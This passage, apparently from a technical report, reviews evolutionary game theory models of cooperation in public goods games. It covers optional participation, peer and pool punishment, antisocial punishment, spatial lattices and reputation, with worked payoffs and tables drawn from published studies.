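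Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2003), in *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game*, tested the cycle with 280 biology students in groups of 14. In each of 57 rounds, the computer picked six members of a group. Each could take €1.25 or join a game in which a contribution of €1.25 grew by a factor of 3.6. For the first seven rounds, the experimenters displayed invented decisions that made one strategy seem the most common. In the eighth round, the students' real choices followed the cycle. They most often stayed out after seeing mostly defectors, contributed after seeing mostly loners, and defected after seeing mostly cooperators.

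The experimenters then displayed the true decisions for 50 rounds. When the most common strategy changed, it moved in the predicted direction significantly more often than in the opposite one. In the last 30 rounds, students stayed out about 32 per cent of the time, cooperated 30 per cent and defected 38 per cent. The theory predicts at least 42 per cent loners, so students took more risks than expected. Those who joined also cooperated more often than predicted, 43 per cent of the time instead of 38. Cooperators earned €1.32 on average, not significantly different from the loner's €1.25, and defectors earned slightly more, at €1.46. The experiment supports the order of the cycle, but it does not show that people imitate high earners, because students who had worked out for themselves which choice paid best would have behaved the same way.

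#### How punishers get a foothold

Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, added punishing cooperators to this cycle. They credit the idea to James Fowler, but point out that his model let a single cooperator play the game alone. With that corrected, the equations for an infinite population give no clear answer, so they studied a finite population of 100 players, with N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1. Each act of punishment costs the target 1 and the punisher 0.3. Punishment is harsher here than in the example above, because four punishers in a group take 4 from a defector instead of 1.

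The table gives the share of time that the population spends with each strategy if mutations are rare.

| Version of the game | D | C | Loners | P_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory, with punishers | 100% | 0% | – | 0% |
| Optional, without punishers | 13% | 39% | 48% | – |
| Optional, with punishers | 5% | 14% | 9% | 72% |
| Optional, punishers also fine loners | 8% | 24% | 28% | 40% |

Punishers cannot invade a population of defectors. A punishing cooperator in a group with four defectors earns 0.6, but contributes 1 and spends 1.2 on punishment, so it ends with −1.6. But loners replace defectors, and punishers can invade loners. If two punishing cooperators join the same game while the other three players stay out, each earns 2, twice as much as a loner. If a defector joins a punishing cooperator instead, each receives 1.5 from the pool, but the defector is fined 1 and keeps only 0.5,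 less than the 1 it would have earned by staying out. If its partner were an ordinary cooperator, the defector would keep the full 1.5.

A single cooperator among 99 loners, whether punishing or ordinary, takes over the population with a probability of about 7 per cent. A single defector takes over a population of ordinary cooperators with a probability of about 8 per cent, but has almost no chance against punishing cooperators. Only ordinary cooperators can replace them, through drift, with a probability of 1 per cent. The population therefore spends far more time made up of punishing cooperators than of any other type.

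Opting out therefore does not prevent second-order free riding. Cooperators still replace punishers by drift, and defectors then replace the cooperators. But when players can opt out, defectors give way to loners, which gives punishers another chance. In the compulsory game, a population of 100 that started with only punishers ended up with defectors and stayed there, unless mutations were very frequent. Hauert and colleagues attribute this exception to the constant supply of defectors, which keeps punishers active.

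They also let punishers fine cooperators who did not punish, which made hardly any difference. A punisher can recognise such a cooperator only if the group also contains a defector, and the three types are seldom present together when mutations are rare. Fining loners as well reduced the punishers' share of time from 72 to 40 per cent, as the table shows. Fining loners makes an established population of punishers more stable, but makes it harder for punishers to establish themselves.

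The remedy works only in games that people can leave, and Hauert and colleagues note that nobody can opt out of sharing the climate. It also requires that only contributors, not loners or defectors, can impose fines. In the main version, only defectors are fined. Rand and Nowak later let loners and defectors punish too, and found that punishment then no longer increased cooperation.

### Separate territories on a lattice

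In a well-mixed population, C and P_C meet the same defectors, so they differ only in the cost of punishing. On a lattice they can have different neighbours. Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary establishment of moral and double moral standards through spatial interactions*, found that this can let P_C outcompete C, without opting out or punishment of non-punishers. They used the lattice and imitation rule described earlier, with β and γ as maxima per group.

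One of their simulations had r = 4.4 and β = γ = 0.1, so the fine equaled the cost of imposing it. The strategies started at random positions in equal numbers. After 10 iterations (one iteration gives each player on average one chance to pass on its strategy), defectors were the most common. After 100, ordinary cooperators were the most common, because clusters of them earned well. After 500, ordinary and punishing cooperators held separate territories with defectors in between. By 2,000, ordinary cooperators had died out, leaving a large majority of punishing cooperators and a few defectors.

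The separation happens because of drift, the same process that ruins punishers in a mixed population. Early on, defectors overrun most of the lattice and leave small, scattered islands of contributors. Inside an island, away from defectors, C and P_C earn the same and replace each other at random. Because the islands are small, each soon contains only one of the two. Ordinary cooperators can then no longer free-ride on punishers, and each type competes with defectors separately.

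Punishing cooperators do better in that contest. The table adds punishment, with β = 1 and γ = 0.4, to the earlier lattice examples for r = 3.

| Position | C | D facing C | P_C | D facing P_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight front between contributors and defectors | 5.8 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 2.45 |
| One contributor a step ahead of the front, and a defector beside it | 2.2 | 5.4 | 0.9 | 3.15 |
| Lone defector inside a cluster, and a contributor next to it | 8.8 | 12 | 8.6 | 7 |

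The punisher loses some payoff in every position, but the defector loses more, so punishing always improves the punisher's payoff relative to the defector's. This relative gain is greatest inside a cluster of punishers, where all four companions punish a lone defector in each of its five groups. The defector loses 5β, while each neighbour loses only γ/2 by punishing it, which is one tenth as much when β = γ. This helps to explain why punishing cooperators could win in the simulation at r = 4.4. Defectors broke up the territory of ordinary cooperators more easily, and punishing cooperators then moved into the areas that ordinary cooperators had lost.

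*Punish, but not too hard* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010), a companion study, maps the outcome of the game with only C, D and P_C at r = 3.8, where C and D can coexist without punishment. As β increases, ordinary cooperators disappear suddenly at a threshold and punishing cooperators replace them. Defectors then decline gradually, and at γ = 0.1 they die out at β of about 0.326. If γ is above about 0.65, P_C and D do not coexist at any fine, but a large enough fine still lets punishing cooperators take over the lattice.

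In a mixed population, punishers thus lose ground to cooperators as long as defectors are present, whereas on the lattice, defectors eliminate the cooperators. If the fine is so high that defectors die out early, C and P_C are left with equal payoffs, and their clusters merge so slowly that some simulations needed up to ten million iterations. Helbing and colleagues report that punishing cooperators eventually win because they are in the majority by the time the defectors have gone. But when payoffs are equal, a strategy's chance of taking over equals its share of the population, so a majority makes victory likely but not certain. Rare mutations speed up the process by producing new defectors, who again put ordinary cooperators at a disadvantage.

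The result does not depend much on the details of the lattice. Punishing cooperators also displaced ordinary ones in groups of 9, 13, 21 and 25, and the outcome was similar on random networks with four neighbours per player. Helbing and colleagues expect defectors to win in very large groups where everybody interacts with everybody else, as they do in well-mixed populations. Defectors also take over the whole lattice at low r unless the fine is high compared with the cost of punishing. In some other lattice models, defectors, ordinary cooperators and punishers keep replacing one another in a cycle.

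Both studies also include a hypocritical strategy that contributes nothing but fines other non-contributors. *Punish, but not too hard* labels this strategy P_D, which in this report means the antisocial punisher, who fines contributors. With r = 3.8 and a punishment cost below about 0.095, hypocrites and ordinary cooperators can together drive out defectors. The hypocrites exploit the cooperators but keep defectors away from them. But hypocrites also fine one another, so a higher fine reduces their numbers. Once the fine is high enough, they die out, leaving the same mixture of C and D as without punishment.

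In all these simulations, only non-contributors can be fined. P_C's advantage at the border with defectors comes entirely from this restriction. On a straight front, the defector loses 1.75β and the punishing cooperator only 1.75γ. If defectors could also impose fines, punishing cooperators would lose a similar amount, and so would ordinary cooperators on their own fronts.

### A fund that fines those who do not pay

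The punishment considered so far is peer punishment, which individuals carry out after the game. In pool punishment, people pay into a fund before the game, and the fund is then used to fine free riders. Sigmund and colleagues compare this with paying for a police force instead of taking the law into one's own hands. They note that many small societies hire an enforcer, and cite Elinor Ostrom's book *Governing the Commons* for examples of shared pastures, irrigation systems and fisheries whose users pay for enforcement.

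With peer punishment, second-order free riders can be identified only when there is a defector to punish. A punishment fund exposes them even when everybody contributes to the public good, because anyone can see who has paid into it. The fund can therefore punish non-payers as defectors. It also avoids an endless series of higher-order free riders, because one payment covers the punishment of both groups.

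The model of Sigmund and colleagues is a variant of the optional game. Each contribution of 1 is multiplied by r = 3 and goes only to the other members. Groups have up to five members, and a loner earns 1. Paying into the fund costs 0.7, and each free rider loses 0.7 for every member who has paid. Each act of peer punishment costs the punisher 0.7 and the target 0.7.

In a group of five fund payers, each earns 3 − 1 − 0.7 = 1.3. If the fund fines only defectors, a cooperator who does not pay earns 2, even though there are no defectors to punish. Cooperators therefore replace fund payers through selection rather than drift, which makes a fund that does not fine non-payers less stable than peer punishment. If the fund does fine non-payers, the same cooperator loses 2.8 and ends with −0.8. A defector ends with 0.2 and a loner with 1, so no fund payer gains by switching.

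Sigmund and colleagues calculate the long-run shares of time assuming that mutations are rare and players always copy someone who earns more.

| Strategies available besides C, D and loners | Who gets fined | Share of time with punishers |
|---|---|---|
| Fund payers | Defectors only | 1/7 |
| Fund payers | Defectors and non-payers | All |
| Peer punishers | Defectors, with or without non-punishers | (M + 2)/(M + 8) |

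By the last formula, a population of 100 consists of peer punishers 94 per cent of the time, and a population of 1,000 does 99 per cent of the time. The formula follows from how the population enters and leaves each state. A lone contributor among loners has nobody to play with and earns the same as they do, so its strategy is equally likely to vanish or to gain a second player. Once there are two contributors, they earn more than loners and their strategy spreads. This is true of both C and P_C, so each follows the loners half the time. But the population can leave P_C only by drifting to C, which succeeds once in M attempts, so leaving P_C takes M times as long on average as leaving any other state. Fining non-punishers does not change this, because punishers never see them fail to punish.

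When fund payers and peer punishers compete in the same population, the outcome again depends on whether the fund fines non-payers. If it does not, peer punishers are present about 95 per cent of the time in a population of 100. If it does, fund payers take over permanently but everyone is poorer, which Sigmund and colleagues describe as efficiency "traded for stability".

By the paper's own numbers, this is a poor trade. A population of peer punishers earns 2 per head because it has nobody to punish, while fund payers earn 1.3, only 0.3 more than loners. Peer punishment does collapse on rare occasions, but weighting each state by its share of time, a population of 100 with peer punishment still earns about 1.94 per head on average. The same calculation favours peer punishment in a population of any size. The fund wins even though it leaves people worse off, because no other strategy can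 replace it once the population has reached it.

Stability matters more when people often try other strategies at random. When about one decision in a hundred was a random switch, cooperation under peer punishment broke down and loners took over. Cooperation survived much higher rates of random switching when a fund fined non-payers. But payers must earn more than loners in this game, so the fee has to be less than r − 1 − σ, which is 1 here. In a compulsory game, neither type of punishment becomes established, and the population consists of defectors.

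The fund has wider powers than peer punishers have in the other two remedies. It fines defectors, cooperators who do not pay into it, and peer punishers, who do not pay into it either. Peer punishers do not fine those who pay into the fund, but Sigmund and colleagues explain that this assumption makes no difference, because nobody defects in a population with only these two types, so the fund payers never reveal that they would not punish a defector in person. The paper does not say how people set up the fund or who prevents it from abusing its powers. It also assumes that only contributors can have one. Boyd and Richerson's argument implies that if defectors in a compulsory game could set up a fund that fined contributors and non-payers, it would be just as hard to displace.

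## Antisocial punishment when anyone can meet anyone

In the models of opting out, separate territories and punishment funds, nobody could fine a player for contributing. Here defectors can, in a compulsory game where groups form at random. Under the earlier condition for when contributing raises a player's payoff, one antisocial punisher offsets one punishing cooperator. But that condition leaves out the cost of punishing. Antisocial punishers also bear this cost, which can make them easier to displace than plain defectors.

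### How many punishing cooperators it takes

Take a population with only two strategies, where a share p plays P_C and everyone else plays D. Both can expect the same amount A from the contributions of others, so with β and γ as maxima per group their payoffs are

π_PC = A + r/G − 1 − γ(1 − p), π_D = A − βp.

P_C earns more, and so gains ground, when

p > (1 − r/G + γ)/(β + γ).

If everyone else plays P_D instead, punishing cooperators also lose β(1 − p) in fines, and antisocial punishers pay γp to impose them:

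π_PC = A + r/G − 1 − (β + γ)(1 − p), π_PD = A − (β + γ)p.

P_C now gains ground when

p > 1/2 + (1 − r/G)/(2(β + γ)).

This calculation uses Szolnoki and Perc's payoffs. *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* (Powers, Taylor and Bryson, 2012) derives formulas for the same two contests, and they reduce to the ones here once the symbols are converted. The table gives both thresholds for r = 3, G = 5 and β = 0.8.

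| Punishment cost γ | Share of P_C needed against D | Share of P_C needed against P_D |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

When the cost of punishing, γ, is close to zero, antisocial punishment raises the threshold for punishing cooperators from half the population to three quarters. At γ = 0.36 it makes hardly any difference, and at γ = 0.6 antisocial punishers are easier to displace than plain defectors. The threshold against antisocial punishers minus the threshold against plain defectors equals [β − γ − (1 − r/G)]/(2(β + γ)), so antisocial punishment raises the threshold only when β − γ exceeds 1 − r/G, which is 0.4 here. In that case, punishing cooperators lose more from being fined than antisocial punishers lose from imposing the fines.

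When punishing barely reduces the punisher's own payoff (γ close to 0), a few antisocial punishers are enough to change the result. If 60 per cent of the population are cooperators who punish (P_C) and the other 40 per cent are defectors who don't, P_C earns 0.08 more than the defectors. That advantage disappears if a quarter of the defectors, a tenth of the whole population, start to punish contributors.

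Heavier fines do not solve the problem. As the fine β grows, the share of punishing cooperators needed to beat plain defectors (D) falls towards zero, but the share needed to beat antisocial punishers (P_D) never falls below one half, because both sides receive the heavier fine. With β = 5 and γ = 0.36, punishing cooperators must make up 14 per cent of the population to beat D and 54 per cent to beat P_D. Even when nobody can punish contributors, a large enough majority of defectors wins in a well-mixed population however heavy the fine, as *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) also finds.

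Plain defectors are second-order free riders on antisocial punishment. They suffer the same fines as antisocial punishers and benefit equally from the harm done to contributors, but because they do not punish, their payoff is higher by γ times the share of contributors in the population. They therefore gain on antisocial punishers as long as any contributors remain. Powers and colleagues found this effect in a simulation of a single group of 500 players that started with equal numbers of all four strategies. Contributors died out except for the few that mutation kept producing. Antisocial punishers then settled at around 40 per cent of the population, instead of the 50 per cent expected by chance, because punishing those few contributors kept lowering their payoff. The effect does not rescue cooperation in a well-mixed population, since the plain defectors who replace antisocial punishers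 do not contribute either.

### When players often switch at random

Because of these thresholds, the outcome depends on the population's initial mix of strategies. Frequent mutation weakens that dependence by keeping every strategy present. Earlier work had concluded that this helps cooperation, since defectors always meet some punishers. Hauser and colleagues tested whether frequent mutation still helps cooperation when it also produces antisocial punishers.

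They simulated a Moran process with 100 players, groups of five and r = 3. Each act of punishment costs the punisher 0.3 and the target 1, so in the per-group terms used above γ is 1.2 and β is 4. They compared three sets of strategies. The first contains only cooperators and defectors, and the second adds cooperators who punish defectors. The third contains all eight strategies, since each player either contributes or does not, and can punish contributors, non-contributors, both or neither. This full set includes cooperators who punish other cooperators and defectors who punish other defectors.

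The effect is easiest to calculate when nearly every change of strategy is random. All strategies are then almost equally common, and selection favours contributing if contributors earn more on average than the population as a whole. Putting the simulation's values into the payoffs gives the following differences.

| Strategies available | Average payoff of contributors minus average payoff of everyone |
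|---|---|
| C and D | −0.21 |
| C, D and P_C | +0.24 |
| All eight | −0.21 |

Adding only prosocial punishment makes contributing worthwhile if each fine exceeds about 0.47. With all eight strategies, the payoff difference between contributors and non-contributors is the same as without punishment, whatever the size of the fine. Half of the strategies punish contributors and half punish non-contributors, so both groups lose the same amount in fines. Both also spend the same amount on punishing.

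Hauser and colleagues call this limit physically unrealistic, because players who always choose at random learn nothing. But their simulations gave qualitatively the same result over a wide range of mutation rates, starting at about 1%. Cooperation did no better when they made selection up to ten times weaker or stronger. With the full set of strategies, those that punish defectors also never made up more than half of the population. They found the same cancellation in an optional game with 24 strategies.

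The exact cancellation depends on assuming that a random switch is equally likely to lead to any strategy. With these values, contributing earns a higher payoff than defecting once punishers of defectors outnumber punishers of contributors by about 10.5 per cent of the population. People trying out new behaviour may well produce such a surplus. Participants in Boston rarely punished contributors, so random experimentation there would presumably produce many more prosocial punishers than antisocial ones. In Muscat or Athens it might produce about as many of each. The result therefore supports including antisocial punishment more strongly than it supports the claim that the two kinds always cancel.

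### Groups that grow and disperse

Cooperation might do better if people live in separate groups for a time, because groups with more contributors prosper. Some theorists had argued, without a formal model, that this should favour prosocial punishment even when antisocial punishment is possible. Powers and colleagues built a model to test this argument.

Their population is a pool of 500 individuals who form random groups of n founders. Within each group, individuals reproduce according to their payoffs for T generations, with no limit on the group's size. Everyone then returns to the pool, which is cut back to 500 with the strategies in the same proportions, and new groups form. Groups that grew more therefore make up a larger part of the pool. Each contribution costs 0.1 and produces 0.9 for the group, so r is 9 in the terms used here. Being punished by everyone would cost an individual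 0.5, and punishing everyone would cost 0.1.

If groups disperse after one generation, cooperation without punishment spreads when groups have fewer than nine members, because each contributor then gets back more than it contributes. In the simulations, punishment changes this limit.

| Punishers present at the start | Cooperation spreads in groups of fewer than |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Prosocial only | 14 |
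| Antisocial only | 7 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 9 |

The two kinds of punishment again cancelled each other, whatever the ratio of the fine to the cost of punishing. Antisocial punishment alone also stopped cooperation in groups of seven and eight, where contributors get back at least what they put in from their own contribution. This is because, in a contest between C and P_D, cooperators gain ground only if their share exceeds (1 − r/G + β)/(β + γ). Even with r = 5.5 and G = 5, where there is no social dilemma, cooperators need 78 per cent of the population if β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1. The rule that contributors win a well-mixed population whenever r exceeds G therefore holds if all four strategies start out equally common, but not if almost everybody punishes contributors.

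Prosocial punishment has an additional advantage when groups stay together for longer. Within a group, defectors multiply faster than contributors unless punishment stops them. In the model, a group of punishing cooperators and plain defectors ends up cooperating if more than a third of its founders are punishers. Such groups then grow faster for as long as they last. When nobody punished contributors, the largest group size at which cooperation spread therefore rose with T.

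Antisocial punishers make such groups rarer. If the other founders are antisocial punishers, punishing cooperators must make up more than 7/12 (58 per cent) of the group. (The paper's text gives 5/12, which is the share of antisocial punishers at the same boundary.) Suppose a quarter of the pool are punishing cooperators and groups have ten founders. By chance, about 22 per cent of groups start with more than a third punishing cooperators, but only 2 per cent with more than 7/12. The second percentage soon becomes negligible as group size increases, because larger groups resemble the pool more closely. With antisocial punishment, cooperation spread only in much smaller groups, and keeping groups together for longer helped less.

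The harm also depends on the size of the fine. With the cost of punishing fixed at 0.1 and the fine below 0.4, adding antisocial punishment did not change the range of group sizes in which cooperation spread. This agrees in direction with the condition on β − γ, although the formula for a single isolated group puts the boundary at 0.2.

All these results concern populations in which punishers are already common. Powers and colleagues chose equal starting shares and say they studied how punishment persists rather than how it first arises. They also assume that everybody in a group interacts with everybody else. A large group with internal structure could behave more like several small ones, though cooperation might then survive without punishment.

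### Punishers who wait for a quorum

A rare punishing cooperator does badly partly because it punishes alone. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010), each punisher first gives up some payoff to signal that it is willing to punish. If enough others signal, the punishers cooperate and jointly punish defectors. If not, they defect and punish nobody, so a lone punisher loses only what it gave up to signal. The total payoff that punishers give up to punish one defector also falls as more of them take part.

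In their main example, groups have 18 members and stay together for 25 rounds on average. If groups form completely at random, punishers cannot spread from very small numbers. They can spread if group members are slightly related, about as closely as in hunter-gatherer groups, provided that a contribution produces four times its cost and the quorum is no more than four punishers. A population with a quorum of four achieves about two thirds of the gains that higher quorums would bring.

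Only contributors can organise punishment in that model. McCabe and Rand (2014), in *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators*, gave defectors the same ability. Coordinated prosocial punishers could still invade a population of defectors who do not punish, but not a population of coordinated antisocial punishers, probably because a few prosocial punishers lack a quorum while their opponents have one.

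How much this matters depends on whether antisocial punishers can stay common. In the model of Boyd and colleagues, signaling lowers punishers' payoffs in every group, even if they never punish. If it also lowered antisocial punishers' payoffs, defectors who never signal would earn more and should gradually replace them, which would let prosocial punishers invade again. If antisocial punishers can coordinate without lowering their payoffs, only chance removes them.

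### When people know who punishes

In the quorum model, a punisher can gain personally if its support completes the quorum. In the other models so far, punishers gain nothing that players who leave punishing to others do not also gain. Hilbe and Traulsen (2012), in *Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders*, argue that this is because the interactions are anonymous. If others can learn how someone punishes, a reputation for punishing defectors leads them to cooperate, while a reputation for punishing cooperators gives them a reason not to.

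Their main model is a two-player game with two stages. A coin toss makes one player the donor and the other the recipient. The donor can pay c to give the recipient a benefit b. The recipient can then pay γ to take β from the donor, so fines and costs here are per act. Recipients follow one of four rules, punishing only defectors (responsible), only cooperators (antisocial), everybody (spiteful) or nobody.

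With probability λ the donor knows which rule the recipient follows. Some donors always cooperate and others always defect. Opportunists cooperate if they know that the recipient punishes only defectors, and defect if they know that the recipient follows any other rule. Without this information, some opportunists cooperate and others defect. Each player combines one of these four donor strategies with one of four recipient rules, which gives 16 strategies.

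The table gives the recipient's average payoff with b = 4, γ = 1 and λ = 0.3.

| Recipient punishes | Donor always cooperates | Opportunist, cooperates by default | Opportunist, defects by default | Donor always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defectors only | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Nobody | 4 | 2.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperators only | 3 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Everybody | 3 | 1.8 | −1 | −1 |

Punishing cooperators never gives a higher payoff than punishing nobody, and it gives a lower one whenever a donor cooperates. Punishing defectors can raise a player's payoff against opportunists because it changes what they do. Against an opportunist who defects by default, the responsible recipient receives b with probability λ and loses γ otherwise, for an average of λb − (1 − λ)γ. This is positive when λ > γ/(b + γ), here 20 per cent. In a population of 80 players, as Hilbe and Traulsen simulated, the exact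 threshold is 19 per cent.

When selection is strong and mutations are rare, a population below this threshold spends all its time in four states without cooperation, a quarter in each, and in two of them everybody is an antisocial punisher. Above the threshold, it spends about 90 per cent of its time with cooperating donors and responsible recipients. Antisocial punishers can still become common among defectors by drift, but drift also produces opportunists, and responsible punishers can invade those.

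Second-order free riding still occurs, but it takes more steps. In the most common state, everybody punishes defectors and cooperates opportunistically. Drift can replace the opportunists with donors who always cooperate, and then replace the punishers with recipients who don't punish. Defectors can invade only after both changes.

#### What the result depends on

Hilbe and Traulsen varied most of their assumptions. The threshold was the same with 128 strategies, which include every way a donor could respond to a recipient's reputation. It also mattered little whether players tried a random strategy once in ten updates or once in ten thousand, so how often people experiment does not alone explain the difference from Hauser and colleagues' result. When selection was very weak, however, cooperation fell behind, because all strategies were about equally common and only one of the four recipient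 rules rewards cooperation. Hauser and colleagues calculated much the same effect.

The fine must exceed the cost of cooperating, or the threat of it changes nobody's behaviour. Retaliation makes reputations harder to build. To represent punishment that always provokes retaliation, Hilbe and Traulsen made punishing as costly as being punished, with γ = β = 3. The information threshold rose from roughly 20 to 40 per cent, and responsible punishment still evolved above it. Wrong information is more dangerous than retaliation. With λ at 30 per cent, responsible punishment remained common while fewer than about one reputation in ten was false, but defectors took over when errors were more frequent.

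Group size is the most serious limit. Hilbe and Traulsen define λ as the probability that a player knows how all their companions punish. In a public goods game with m players, responsible punishers can invade non-punishing opportunists if λ > mγ/(rc + mγ). With r = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.5, the threshold is 45 per cent for five players, 77 per cent for twenty and 94 per cent for a hundred. Knowing about everyone also becomes harder as groups grow. If players learned about each companion independently, reaching the threshold would require an 82 per cent chance of knowing each one's behaviour in a group of five, and nearly 99 per cent in a group of twenty. Hilbe and Traulsen suggest that this is why large societies rely on central institutions for punishment.

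In groups, antisocial punishers can again cancel the effect of responsible ones. Opportunists who know how their companions punish contribute only if responsible punishers outnumber antisocial ones, and opportunists without this information follow their default. A single responsible punisher in a group otherwise made up of antisocial punishers therefore changes nobody's behaviour and loses money by punishing, whereas in a pair it could have persuaded its partner to contribute. Responsible punishment can spread only after drift has replaced the antisocial punishers with players who do not punish. This happened in the simulations with groups of five, and responsible punishment became common above the threshold.

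The laboratory evidence fits the model only in part. Participants in the sixteen cities did not learn who had punished them, which corresponds to λ = 0, and the model predicts that antisocial punishment can survive without reputation. In the model, though, it survives because nobody contributes, so antisocial punishers never have to pay to punish anyone. Participants in Muscat and Athens paid to punish people who had contributed. Anonymity alone does not explain this, and the model leaves out any gain in rank or satisfaction from revenge.

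*Reputation and Punishment sustain cooperation in the Optional Public Goods Game* (2021) reports that when people can leave the game, reputation alone raises cooperation slightly and punishment alone does not raise it, but the two together produce high cooperation despite antisocial punishment. Reputation partly replaces punishment, so people need less of it.

#### Institutions that everyone can see

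It is easier to know whether a punishment fund exists than how each group member behaves. García and Traulsen modelled such funds with groups of five and r = 3, where each contribution benefits only the other members. Players can support a fund that fines defectors, one that fines contributors, both or neither. Supporting a fund lowers a player's payoff by 0.7 if the fund has enough supporters to operate, and each supporter adds 1.5 to the fine.

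In the first model, players cannot tell which funds exist before deciding whether to contribute, and can opt out of the game as loners. Allowing funds that fine contributors reduced the share of cooperators by about six percentage points, although these funds never became common. Their supporters mostly helped to replace cooperators and were then replaced by plain defectors or loners.

The result changed when players could see the funds before deciding. Cooperation then depended on a minority who supported the prosocial fund and a majority of opportunists who contributed only when it existed. A supporter receives 3 from the other four players' contributions, contributes 1 and pays a fee of 0.7, which leaves 1.3. An opportunist pays no fee and earns 2 if at least one of the other four is a supporter, but 0 otherwise. The two earn the same on average when 23 per cent of players are supporters,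 and about 73 per cent of groups then have a fund and cooperate. If a fund needs two supporters to operate, the share of supporters rises to 43 per cent and cooperation stays almost the same.

Antisocial funds cannot invade this mixture. A lone supporter of an antisocial fund contributes nothing and benefits from four contributors, but it pays the fee and loses at least 1.5 to the prosocial fund, so it earns at most 0.8. The mixture also evolves when nobody can leave the game, whereas pool punishment in the model of Sigmund and colleagues does not. Players who would contribute if a fund existed can spread through a population of defectors by drift, and supporters of a fund can then invade.

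García and Traulsen assume that the supporters' payments cover the cost of making the fund visible and that an established fund fines the people it is meant to fine. They name corruption as one way a real institution could fail to fine the right people.

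## Optional games in which non-participants can punish

In a compulsory game between strangers, punishing cooperators need a large majority before they can displace defectors. An optional game lets them avoid this threshold, because loners replace defectors and cooperators then replace loners. In the model of Hauert and colleagues, this cycle let punishing cooperators hold the population 72 per cent of the time, but no other type could punish. Rand and Nowak let every type of player punish every other, including players who had stayed out of the game.

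### How each type blocks its invader

In this model a player contributes, defects or stays out, and decides separately whether to punish contributors, defectors and loners. Three actions and eight combinations of punishment give 24 strategies. Some look odd, such as staying out, collecting the loner's payoff σ and then paying to fine every contributor. A punisher loses γ for each target, and a target loses β for each punisher. In the main example, 100 players meet in random groups of five, with r = 3, σ = 1, γ = 0.3 and β = 1.

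Without punishment, each type can be invaded by one other type. The table shows what a lone invader earns in a group with four residents, depending on whether they punish it.

| Residents | Invader | Payoff in a group of residents only | Invader's payoff, residents do not punish | Invader's payoff, residents punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | Defector | 2 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| Defectors | Loner | 0 | 1 | −3 |
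| Loners | Cooperator | 1 | 1 | −3 |

As before, a cooperator among loners gains nothing until a second cooperator joins its group, when both earn 2. If the other three members are loners who punish contributors, the two cooperators end with −1 each. Punishment can therefore stop the cycle at any of its three stages. Cooperators can stop defectors from spreading by punishing them, defectors can stop loners in the same way, and loners can stop cooperators.

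None of these blocks is permanent. When everyone can punish, defectors and loners face the same second-order free-rider problem as cooperators. Non-punishers of the same type replace the punishers by drift, and the next invader then succeeds.

To test how much the outcome depends on the payoffs, Rand and Nowak calculated the share of time the population spends with each strategy for 100,000 random sets of payoff values, assuming rare mutations. They drew r between 1 and 5, σ between 0 and r − 1, γ between 0 and 5, and β between γ and 5γ. The table gives the average shares.

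| Punishment available | Contributors | Defectors | Loners |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 18% | 48% |
| Cooperators can punish defectors | 87% | 6% | 8% |
| Everybody can punish everybody | 34% | 30% | 37% |

With all 24 strategies, the population consisted of contributors less than half of the time in more than 98 per cent of the parameter sets. It spent about 89 per cent of its time with strategies that punish the type that usually invades them, and almost none with strategies that punish their own type. Loners who punish contributors made up 31 per cent of the total, while defectors who do so, the antisocial punishers of the earlier models, made up only 8 per cent. Nearly all of these defectors also punished loners, and this is what protects them.

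The cycle partly rescues cooperation. When Rand and Nowak ran the same calculation without the option to stay out, contributors almost vanished, and plain defectors and antisocial punishers each made up the population half of the time. The option to leave therefore raises cooperation from almost nothing to a third, but punishment does not raise it further. Punishment probably makes people poorer, because the population spends more time as defectors, who earn nothing among themselves, and less as loners, who earn σ. Rand and Nowak compare this to a tragedy of the commons, since everyone would gain if all types gave up punishing, but a type that gave it up alone would lose its protection.

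Raising the mutation rate to one update in a hundred reduced the share of the population using each kind of punishment from about 40 to about 25 per cent, but contributors still made up 34 per cent.

### High returns and light fines

The parameter sets that produced a lot of cooperation combined a large r with a very small β. Among the sets where the population consisted of contributors more than 65 per cent of the time, the average fine was 0.11, compared with 7.45 in the whole sample and a contribution of 1 per player.

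The payoffs suggest why a light fine helps cooperators more than defectors or loners. Suppose r = 4.8, σ = 1 and β = 0.11. A defector in a group with four cooperators earns 3.84, only 0.04 more than it would by contributing, so four fines totalling 0.44 remove the incentive to defect. A loner among four defectors also loses 0.44 but keeps 0.56, while the defectors earn nothing, so the fine does not protect defectors from loners. Two cooperators among three punishing loners lose 0.33 each but keep 3.47, against the loners' 1, so the fine at most slows the spread of cooperators among loners.

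With heavy fines, punishers block invasion at all three stages of the cycle. The population then leaves each stage only after drift has removed the punishers. This takes about as long at every stage, so the shares stay close to a third whatever r is. Light fines do not help either when r is low, because the cycle produces little cooperation even without punishment. Rand and Nowak found that lowering β greatly increased the ratio of contributors to punishers of contributors when r was above 4, and greatly reduced it when r was below 2. In most of 10,000 parameter sets, a small change in r affected this ratio more than the same change in any other parameter.

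More antisocial punishment goes with less cooperation, both across parameter sets and across the sixteen cities. Rand and Nowak suggest that the cities differ because their inhabitants grew up with different values of r and β. Corruption makes public projects more expensive, which lowers r, and they take violent crime as a sign of severe private punishment, and so of a high β. This is possible, but every laboratory used the same r and the same fines, so the explanation requires participants to bring habits from outside the laboratory. It also relies on the same kind of country-level comparison as the link with the rule of law.

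### Should loners be able to punish?

García and Traulsen (2012), in *Leaving the loners alone*, objected to the assumption that people who stay out of a game take part in the punishment that follows it. They proposed that loners should neither punish nor be punished, which leaves nine strategies: four for contributors, four for defectors, and one for loners. Defectors can still punish contributors, but punishing cooperators again become the most common type if mutations are rare.

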